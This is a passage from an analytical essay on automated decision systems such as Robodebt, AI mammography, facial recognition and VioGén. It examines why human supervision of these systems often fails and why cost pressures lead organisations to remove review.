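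The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening had not detected and that doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (plausible range 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20 per cent, which it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) announced a "12% reduction", but the trial doesn't establish one, because the range includes 1, which would mean no difference.

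Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers, 80.5 per cent compared with 73.8 per cent, with no difference in the rate of false alarms. The counts are a little less impressive. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

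At least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI could not clear a woman by itself. But it could decide that her scan would not get a second reading, which cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. This gave it a small authority over her, because she would otherwise have had that second check.

Results also depend on how radiologists use the software. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment with 758 scans, half of which showed cancer. With AI support, the radiologists raised far fewer false alarms and found 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but they missed 39 that they had found without it. The AI was set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so the experiment may exaggerate how often AI support leads radiologists to miss cancers. The result is still a reason not to assume that a person and a program together catch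 everything that either would catch alone.

These results suggest that people aren't always safer than machines, but the favourable findings on driving and screening don't carry over to Robodebt or MiDAS. Researchers could check the driving and screening software against crashes and later cancers, which were recorded regardless of what the software did. Until after the damage was done, nobody systematically checked whether the people who received automated debt letters owed the money.

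### When the same mistake happens every time

Harm can differ even when error rates are equal. If an agency decides 100,000 cases and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them, there are 5,000 wrong refusals, whether caseworkers or a program made the decisions.

Now suppose all 5,000 people ask for a second look. If the caseworkers' mistakes are independent, a second caseworker repeats the mistake in 5 per cent of these cases, leaving 250 people wrongly refused. Running the same rule on the same facts repeats it in every case, leaving 5,000. In general:

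wrong refusals left = wrong refusals × (1 − share who ask × chance that the second look corrects the mistake).

The last term is 95 per cent if a second caseworker does the review and zero if the same rule does. If only a fifth of people ask for a review, caseworkers still leave 4,050 wrong refusals, so their advantage over the rule depends heavily on people knowing they can ask.

Real caseworkers aren't independent, because they share a handbook, a boss and often the same prejudices. At St George's, for example, the program copied its selectors' bias. If a second caseworker repeated 40 per cent of the first one's mistakes, 2,000 people would remain wrongly refused. That is eight times the figure for independent caseworkers, but still well below 5,000.

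Someone who finds the faulty rule in a program can correct it and rerun every case, while scattered human mistakes have to be found one at a time. The Australian government could identify hundreds of thousands of people for Robodebt refunds partly because a single method had produced their debts. But somebody has to look for the fault first, and a program can repeat a mistake for years while its overall accuracy seems fine.

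*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports a mistake of this kind in a widely used American program. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for extra help, such as more appointments and a dedicated nurse. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the scheme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them. Staff made the final choice, but a patient with a low score could easily miss out without ever knowing the scheme existed.

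The developer wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but trained the program to predict what each patient would cost. Sicker patients tend to cost more, but Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. Suppose two patients each have five chronic illnesses. One spends $10,000 a year on treatment, while the other struggles to get appointments and spends $7,000. The program gives the second patient a lower score because that patient is already getting too little care.

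Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients identified for help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The program did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing those predictions for accuracy would not have revealed the disparity. Recalculating the score would have given the same result.

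The researchers then worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. Doctors, who had been free to enrol patients as they saw fit, had corrected only a small part of the bias. A defender of automation could fairly argue that a better program did more good here than doctors' discretion. But the program was improved only after outsiders had obtained the data and compared the scores with patients' actual health.

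### Policy and technology in Robodebt

The other defence of automation is that, even where a system did more harm than people had done before, the blame lies with those who gave it the task. Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher quoted in the University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021), thinks that "the problem with Robodebt was the policy, not the technology". In his view, the technology did something daft very effectively. Peter Whiteford, quoted in the same article, argues that Robodebt was intentional, not the result of mistakes in design or implementation. Shah, in *Australia's Robodebt scheme*, traces it to a political culture that scapegoated people on welfare.

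Henman makes the political argument more fully in *The computer says ‘DEBT’*. The government had attacked public debt while in opposition and then announced Robodebt as a major savings measure, so the scheme was political before anyone wrote the code. Henman thinks its technical appearance gave ministers cover for reversing the burden of proof and removing officers' discretion, which he calls an abuse of state power over the most vulnerable citizens.

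But Henman still faults the technology, concluding that the algorithm did not do what the government publicly claimed. Besides misapplying the law on income, it sometimes treated one employer as two. If a café traded under one name and paid tax under another, the program might count a waiter's wages twice, which was not any minister's policy. Henman relied on press reports and the early inquiries, writing years before the Royal Commission obtained the internal documents.

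One way to divide the blame is to ask whether a clerk following the same instructions would have made the same errors. A clerk told to divide annual income by 26 would have produced the same false debts, so van den Hengel is right about the averaging in any single case. But a clerk would probably have asked about the café income that the program counted twice, because the two sums were identical and came from similar employers.

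The imaginary clerk leaves out the number of cases, however. At the old pace of about 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to review everything the department planned to pursue. The total harm is roughly

number of cases pursued × chance of a false debt in each × harm from a false debt.

The policy of treating averages as proof raised the chance of a false debt, while automation raised the number of cases. The old method had protected many people simply because checking them was too expensive. To use hypothetical figures, if a discrepancy is likely to bring in $150 and an officer's review costs $400, the department leaves it alone. If a computer can send the demand for $10, pursuing the discrepancy appears to make money.

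Ministers and officials expected this saving. Moynihan writes in *Robodebt* that the goal was to save $4.77 billion, much more than was forecast for the original package, by recovering debts and reducing public service costs. *Australia has a strong hand. Are we playing it well?*, an article from the Australian economic think tank CEDA, notes that the scheme's planners assumed it would cost neither the government nor welfare recipients anything. Automation had made the policy look affordable enough for the government to go ahead, though the promised savings never came.

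Governments can enforce harsh policies without computers. In the Netherlands, officials themselves made most of the false accusations against parents. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for less than a third as long and led to refunds for about 15 times as many people as the Dutch officials had wrongly accused. But the two countries differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to automation.

### Which cases survive both objections

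The automation was most clearly to blame in cases where a machine did something that no policy called for and that a person or a simpler device would very probably not have done. The Therac-25 overdoses at Tyler are one example, because the older machine had the same programming error but its hardware stopped the beam. Another is the dragging of the woman under the Cruise robotaxi. Cruise's cars may still have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers did. That would matter in deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it would not change what caused the injuries from the dragging.

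Automation was also to blame in the Horizon case, at least for the shortfalls that Horizon's errors created. Paper accounts also contain mistakes, but a subpostmaster could search a paper ledger for them. The Post Office's decision to prosecute was a matter of policy.

Automation was only partly to blame for Robodebt and much of MiDAS. People chose to average wages, but automation increased the number of people affected and, in Michigan, produced accusations based on badly imported data.

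The automation is harder to blame for the harm at St George's, where the program largely matched the human selectors' decisions, and in the Dutch scandal, where the all-or-nothing repayment rule caused most of the financial damage. If insurers used Colossus to underpay people, they chose to pay less, although the software made it easier to apply that choice to every claim.

We still have no comparison with people for nH Predict, Tesla's Autopilot or the chatbots. An independent review of an insurer's denials would have to include some made without nH Predict. Tesla could publish crashes per mile with Autopilot on and off, on the same roads and in the same weather. A fair test of chatbots would be harder because some users would otherwise talk to a doctor or a friend, while others would have nobody to talk to.

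## What counts as human supervision and why it fails

Robodebt had compliance officers, Cigna had doctors and Uber's test car had an operator behind the wheel. These people were all supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, so the presence of someone in that role is weak evidence that a system was safe.

To supervise a system adequately, a person needs information, time, skill and the power to reverse its decisions without penalty. If any of these is missing, the supervision is nominal, and mistakes get through that adequate supervision would have stopped.

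### The five conditions

Imagine a program that stops housing benefit when it finds signs of an undeclared partner. It flags a man because a second name appears at his address, but the name belongs to a lodger who moved out last year. A reviewer called Ana has to approve or cancel the stop.

If Ana sees only the flag and a risk score, she can't learn about the lodger, however carefully she reads the screen. She needs the tenancy record, and she can't use it if it takes four minutes to find and she has fifteen seconds. Even with the record and enough time, she may not know that the rules treat lodgers differently from partners. She may also never have seen the program get a case wrong, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases with known errors.

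It is easy to make a supervisor seem to have power they don't have. Ana might be able to add a comment to the file, but the payment would stop anyway. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls choices like this "pseudo-options", and one of its examples is a stop button that doesn't work.

Finally, Ana may be allowed to restore the payment, but she has to write a page of justification to do it. Approving the stop takes one click, and her manager ranks staff by cases closed. Few people in her position would cancel many stops.

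Plenty of one condition can't make up for the lack of another, because a reviewer has to notice a mistake and then also reverse it:

share of mistakes corrected = share noticed × share of those reversed.

If Ana notices 80 per cent of the program's mistakes but dares to reverse only a quarter of those, she corrects 20 per cent of the total. With enough extra time to notice 90 per cent, she would still correct only 22.5 per cent.

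Sterz and colleagues draw a similar list from philosophy and psychology. They say a reviewer needs power over the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention) and "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. The five conditions have a real gap because they leave out intentions. The Dutch officials who investigated parents for benefit fraud had the power to clear them, but had often made up their minds already.

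### How many reviewers it takes

The number of reviewers an organisation needs is

outputs per day × minutes per review ÷ minutes in a shift.

Reviewing 10,000 outputs a day at five minutes each would take about 104 people working eight-hour shifts (10,000 × 5 ÷ 480), before allowing for lunch or sick leave. Five reviewers would have 14.4 seconds for each case, which is still twelve times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each denial.

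Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, made the same point about the people who review Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts. They "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

An organisation that will pay for only five reviewers could have them review a random sample of 480 cases a day properly instead of glancing at all 10,000. If 5 per cent of the outputs are wrong, there are 500 errors a day, and the sample would contain about 24 of them. The other 476 would go uncorrected, but the organisation would learn that its error rate was roughly 3 to 7 per cent, and it could look for what the 24 had in common. It might never learn either thing if the reviewers spent 14 seconds on each of the 10,000 cases.

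The reviewers could also concentrate on doubtful cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a program gives a set of possible answers that has at least a given probability of including the right one. If the set has one answer, it goes through automatically. If there are several, a person picks from them, and on some tasks people choose more accurately this way than from the full range of answers. This only works if the program flags uncertainty in the cases it is likely to get wrong. Robodebt's program, which divided annual income by 26, did not flag any of its results as uncertain.

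### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of why supervising a machine is difficult. It is mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable, and then leave the operators to do whatever the engineers couldn't work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

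Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, though people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

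Taking over is harder still. Skills fade without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. When they ran plants by hand, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that knowledge and has to act when something unusual has gone wrong. The automatic system may even have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it was out of control.

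Bainbridge's most serious irony is that an organisation may install a computer because it makes better decisions than people, then ask those same people to check its decisions. She calls this checking "an impossible task" because they can't follow the computer's reasoning at its own speed and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

She suggests that operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators, and that engineers could design systems that fail obviously. These remedies cost money, and she concludes that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most spending on training.

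For an office reviewer, the 14 seconds matter more than the half-hour limit, because someone with hundreds of files a day is not bored in the way a plant operator is. Office reviewers probably lose skill as plant operators do, though. Nurses who used to assess home care by judgement can recognise when a formula gives a bad result, but successors who have only ever filled in the form may not be able to.

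### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when available evidence contradicts it. It can lead a person to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested the first kind on 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

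| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The study used no real AI product, and no patient depended on the answers, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

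Training in AI did not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six suggestions.

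Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for doctors who got error-free suggestions. The gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since only half the cases contained errors, the drop in those cases was presumably about twice as large.

Given this result, the five conditions are best understood as necessary for good supervision but not sufficient. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, relevant training, other sources to consult and complete freedom to ignore ChatGPT, and nobody punished them for disagreeing with it.

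Information about an AI's reliability can help doctors supervise it. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with suggestions from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The traffic light would be less useful for a mistake that all the models share.

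Extra work, such as Ana's page of justification, can also discourage people from correcting a system. In an experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took more effort.

#### People who resisted the machine

In other studies, people were harder to mislead. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

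On the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The cadets also, sensibly, changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs almost equally often for both.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but they say they can't prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made many people more familiar with AI's mistakes. The public's practice score was also only 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's, but practice scores did not predict who followed bad advice once the researchers had allowed for other differences.

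Both groups also kept their answers after correct advice in 44 to 45 per cent of trials. That figure may overstate how often they rejected good advice, because it may include people who were right to begin with.

Judges also resist algorithmic advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a field trial (sample size 1,891) in which giving judges a risk assessment had no measurable effect on the main outcomes. The review finds no evidence so far that judges use such tools as a shortcut. But most of the judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

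Experiments may disagree largely because they used different people and tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers paid to do many small tasks quickly, who had no stake in the answers. The four that found none all used experts doing work like their own. But experts doing familiar work can also show the bias, as Dratsch's radiologists did.

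### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many governments require a person to oversee official algorithms. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. People mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. The policies are written as if people could, which makes it easier for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them.

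Suppose a city wants a program that decides which children to take from their parents. The public would protest if the program were to decide alone, so the city promises that a social worker will have to approve each decision, and the objections die down. If the social worker has no time to check the decisions and approves them all, the families are no safer than if the program decided alone, but the program is now in use. The promise has then done harm, because without it the city might have dropped the idea.

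Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that there is evidence people can oversee it as proposed. The public would then have a say in whether to go ahead.

The best reply is that his evidence comes largely from people working in conditions that made failure likely. Sterz and colleagues accept that the results are mixed, but point to studies in which operators did catch a system's errors, and to growing knowledge of what helps them. On this view, the way to fix nominal supervision is to specify what reviewers need, and laws that require oversight are a reason to do so. Weak review may also be better than none. In Michigan, fraud findings were reversed less often when staff had some involvement, which suggests this but doesn't prove it.

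I think the reply refutes the claim that oversight can't work, but Green doesn't need a claim that strong. He can accept that good oversight is possible and still insist that an agency shouldn't get credit for it until the agency shows that its own reviewers catch mistakes. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, takes a position between the two. He notes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and wants institutions designed for fallible overseers.

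An agency could test its reviewers by slipping in cases it knows to be wrong. If they catch 20 out of 100, the review stops about a fifth of mistakes of that kind. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. That is a serious worry in a power station, but reviewers in a benefits office might do better if they trusted the computer a little less.

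#### Who gets the blame

Nominal supervision can also shift blame onto the supervisor. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws this idea from several well-known accidents. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person closest to an accident in a complex automated system can absorb the blame. This protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry. The effect can be intentional or unintentional. The operator of Uber's test car, who pleaded guilty while the company faced no charges, fits the description well, even though she had been looking away.

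Sterz and colleagues offer a way to tell when such blame is unfair. They argue that power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. A reviewer who had none of them could not have prevented the harm, and the people who designed the job are better candidates for the blame. If the reviewer had all three but didn't care, the case is one of negligence rather than a crumple zone.

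### Facial recognition and wrongful arrests

Police facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and lists the closest matches. Police rules in the United States commonly classify a match as an investigative lead that can't justify an arrest by itself, so the software formally has no agency over anyone.

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry security image to his old driving licence photograph. The document reporting the match stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. A security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft, then picked Williams out of six photographs. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

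The photo line-up added little to the software's match, because the software searches for people who look like the suspect, and a witness who picks out its match may only be confirming the resemblance. If one person in a million looks enough like a thief to fool a witness, a detective who finds a suspect through a fingerprint or a tip is unlikely to land on one of these people by chance. But the software is designed to find them, and a database of ten million people would contain about ten.

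Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules. Its officers may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up.

Police in other cities have made the same mistake. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is no relation, for indecent exposure after a match and a line-up. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away. In July 2025 officers arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before her lawyer produced bank records showing that she was in Tennessee when the fraud took place.

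The lack of checking extends beyond a few detectives. In January 2025 The Washington Post examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, mostly against their own rules. Wrongful arrests may still be rare among many correct ones, but nobody publishes the figures needed to say how rare.

The detectives had enough time, days or weeks, and the power to drop the case. In a clear case of automation bias, nobody looked at, or gave enough weight to, available information that would have cleared these people, such as a suspect's height or a bank statement.

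Reviewers can still catch some of a system's errors, but they miss others. Fussey and Murray, academics who observed the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition in London, counted 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, eight were the right person and 14 were not.

### VioGén

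Spanish police use a program called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers questions about the case, and the program assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level but can't lower it.

Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept VioGén's risk level in about 95 per cent of cases. In 2024 The New York Times reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The program had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. The article also describes Lobna Hemid, who had a low score when her husband killed her in 2022, some weeks after she went to the police.

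Officers should accept most scores if most are right, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't by itself show that supervision failed. That depends on which scores they change. If 100 of 1,000 assessments are too low and officers raise 50, they have changed 5 per cent of the scores. Those changes correct half of the program's dangerous mistakes if all 50 are among the 100, but only about five mistakes if officers choose at random.

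The 55 deaths don't settle the question either. Far more women have low scores than high ones, so many deaths could occur in the low group even if each woman's risk were small. Protection may also have prevented deaths in the high group. A useful audit would compare later attacks in the cases that officers raised with those in similar cases they left unchanged.

Officers have some influence on the score because they answer the program's questions. But a frightened woman may leave things out of her first statement, and an officer who trusts the score has less reason to ask again.

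### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire at them. It ran on ordinary software in 2003, when it killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

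The program had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at radars like the battery's own. According to the British military inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the sky. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The crew could have held fire, but they lacked the information, time and skill to recognize the error.

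A crew that hesitates over a real missile may die, so trusting an alert quickly can be reasonable. It was risky in Iraq because there were few real missiles. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, noted that the design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the program mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alert would then be wrong nearly a third of the time.

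Bainbridge had described this kind of situation 20 years earlier. She wrote that people can't be the safeguard when a failure develops within seconds, so the automatic response has to be reliable. If it can't be, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, then in her view nobody should build the system.

Human supervision can also fail when people reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

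News reports say Israel uses programs called Gospel and Lavender to suggest targets in Gaza, and US forces use the Maven Smart System to speed up strikes on Iran. Accounts differ on how closely people check the suggestions. Early reports said Israeli operators had only seconds to check each Lavender target, but Kahn and colleagues think this was likely wrong and that the program reflected the levels of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

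### The dismissed drivers

Uber dismissed several drivers, most of them in Britain, by shutting down their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, so their case depended on whether a person had really been involved.

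Uber said that specialists on its risk team had looked into each case and that two of them had to agree before it dismissed anyone. The district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers before dismissing them, and it had not shown the court what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had.

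Uber continued to maintain that people had made the decisions, which could be true in the sense that two employees agreed to every dismissal. But when software flags a driver for fraud, there can be an innocent explanation that often only the driver knows. Two reviewers who never ask the driver are likely to make the same mistake, and adding a third would probably not prevent it.

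## How cost cutting leads organisations to remove supervision

Before dismissing a driver, Uber's reviewers could have phoned to ask for an explanation. The call would have taken an employee's time, while the driver bore most of the loss from a mistaken dismissal. The argument's second premise is that deployers often face this choice and skip the review to save money. A deployer that considers only its own costs will review a case only if the review costs less than the harm it would otherwise expect to bear.

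The earlier example of a £300 review assumed that a review always prevents the harm. Reviewers miss errors, though, so the full rule needs five quantities:

- *e* is the error rate, the share of the system's decisions that are wrong.
- *q* is the chance that a review catches an error and corrects it.
- *H* is the harm that an uncorrected error does, in money.
- *k* is the share of that harm that the deployer bears.
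- *s* is the cost of reviewing one case.

Review pays the deployer if

*e* × *q* × *k* × *H* > *s*,

and it pays society as a whole if

*e* × *q* × *H* > *s*.

Suppose a program gets 5 per cent of benefit claims wrong, each error does $5,000 of harm, and reviewing every claim, at $40 each, would correct 80 per cent of the errors. Each review prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $200 of harm, five times its cost. A deployer that bears a tenth of the harm saves only $20 per review, so it drops the reviews. They would save it money only if it bore more than a fifth of the harm (40 ÷ 200).

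Over 100,000 cases, this deployer saves $4 million on reviewers, but 4,000 more errors go uncorrected and cause $20 million in harm. The deployer bears $2 million of that harm and other people bear $18 million, so the deployer still gains $2 million overall.

The same calculation helps explain why organisations keep nominal supervision instead of scrapping review. If a quick glance at the screen costs $1 and corrects a tenth of the errors, it is worth $2.50 to the deployer. The deployer will therefore pay for the glance but not for the proper review. After costs, the glance does $24 of good per case, compared with $160 for the proper review.

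Some errors also bring in money, such as a false debt that somebody pays or a treatment that an insurer wrongly refuses to cover. If each error earns the deployer an amount *g*, the condition for review becomes

*e* × *q* × (*k* × *H* − *g*) > *s*.

In the example, the deployer pays $500 of the cost of each error. If each error also earns the deployer $1,000, it loses money by correcting them, even when the review is free.

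### What the inequality leaves out

A deployer may lose customers or votes over a scandal even if it never compensates a victim. A higher *k* doesn't capture this well, because damage to a reputation doesn't grow steadily with the number of errors. Three thousand mistakes may do no damage, and then one newspaper story may cost the deployer more than all the reviewers would have. The risk of losing customers also depends on whether people can go elsewhere. In a 2025 survey of 5,801 American customers by the research company Gartner (2026), 54 per cent trusted human agents more than AI for recommendations about products or services, while 32 per cent trusted AI more. A shop has a reason to respond to that preference, but a state agency has less of one because people can't take their unemployment claims to another state.

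Professional duty is missing too. A nurse may reread a file because she thinks it is her job, regardless of what it is worth to her employer. This protects patients only while she is still employed and has time to do it.

The inequality also treats every case alike, although a deployer can choose which ones to review. Suppose a tenth of the claims contain 60 per cent of the errors, perhaps because those claimants have several employers. The error rate in that tenth is 30 per cent, so each review is worth $120 to the deployer, which will pay the $40 cost. In the other nine-tenths, the error rate is about 2.2 per cent. A review is worth about $9 to the deployer and $89 to society, so the deployer still skips many reviews that are worth more to society than they cost.

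Selective review can work well, though, as it did in the Swedish breast screening trial.

The inequality also assumes that harms such as a month without care can be given a price, and that the deployer knows the system's error rate, which many deployers do not.

### Why a deployer may bear so little of the harm

Economists who study accident law have two main explanations for a low *k*. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call them the disappearing defendant problem, when nobody takes the injurer to court, and the judgement-proof problem, when the injurer can't pay what it owes. Roughly,

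*k* = share of the harm that leads to a successful claim × share of those claims that the deployer can pay.

If a fifth of the harm leads to a successful claim and the deployer can pay half of what it owes, *k* is 0.1, as in the example.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. The paper compares the care such a person takes with the efficient level, which minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss from accidents.

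Suppose a $500 precaution reduces the chance of a $100,000 accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It prevents $1,000 of expected loss, so it is worth taking. But an injurer with only $30,000 to lose saves just 1 per cent of $30,000, or $300, and so does not take it.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which injurers pay for any accident they cause. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they failed to take proper care. Taking the $500 precaution would then spare the injurer the whole expected penalty of $600 (2 per cent of $30,000), saving $100 overall. Shavell proves more generally that the judgement-proof problem is less severe under negligence. But the court has to be able to recognise proper care, and it might mistake a signature on every file for that care.

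Insurance doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne, so it may reasonably choose not to insure. If it does insure, how much care it takes depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer may be able to verify cheaply, with behaviour, such as how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. Human review is mostly behaviour, and an insurer could check that a radiation machine has hardware interlocks much more easily than it could find out whether a claims doctor opened a patient's records.

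In later work, Shavell (2005) considered one remedy, which is to require anyone doing something risky to have a minimum level of assets.

Software can make a company judgement-proof without a single large accident, because a program can repeat a small mistake thousands of times. Suppose a company with $5 million runs the benefits program from the first example. Without review, the program's 5,000 errors do $25 million of harm. With review, the company spends $4 million on reviewers and still causes $5 million of harm. If every victim won in court, the company would go bankrupt either way, so it has nothing to gain from review.

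Most of the deployers in the record, however, could have paid for the harm, because they were governments or large companies such as Boeing and UnitedHealth. If they paid for only a small share of it, it was more likely because many victims never claimed or couldn't prove their case. Character.AI, which has filed for bankruptcy, comes closer to Shavell's model, though the lawsuits may not be the main reason for the filing.

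### So-so automation

A low *k* explains why a deployer might skip a review that it could easily afford. In other cases, proper review would cost at least as much as the machine saves.

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) argues that "so-so" automation threatens jobs and wages more than "brilliant" automation does. So-so technologies are just good enough for a firm to adopt but hardly more productive than the workers they replace. Any automation displaces workers from some tasks, but if it also makes production much cheaper, the savings can raise demand for labour elsewhere. The savings from so-so automation are too small to raise that demand much.

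Suppose a clerk costs $10 a case. A machine that costs $2 a case saves $8, which the firm can pass on to customers or spend on other work. A machine that costs $9 a case also replaces the clerk but saves only $1.

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over three decades to faster displacement of workers, slower creation of new tasks for people, and slower productivity growth. They were writing about jobs, but the idea extends to supervision. If proper review costs $3 a case, the $2 machine costs $5 in total, still half as much as the clerk. The $9 machine costs $12, more than the clerk, so this so-so machine is worth buying only if nobody checks it properly. If its unchecked errors do $2 more harm per case than the clerk's, the firm gains $1 a case while society as a whole loses $1.

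Nobody seems to have measured how many automated decision systems are like this. Robodebt, which never achieved its promised savings, looks like one.

### Four ways the money gets into the decision

Organisations usually make this saving through ordinary decisions about budgets, contracts or staffing. The people who make those decisions may not think of them as decisions about supervision, and few managers will have written out an inequality like the one above.

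#### Savings in the budget before launch

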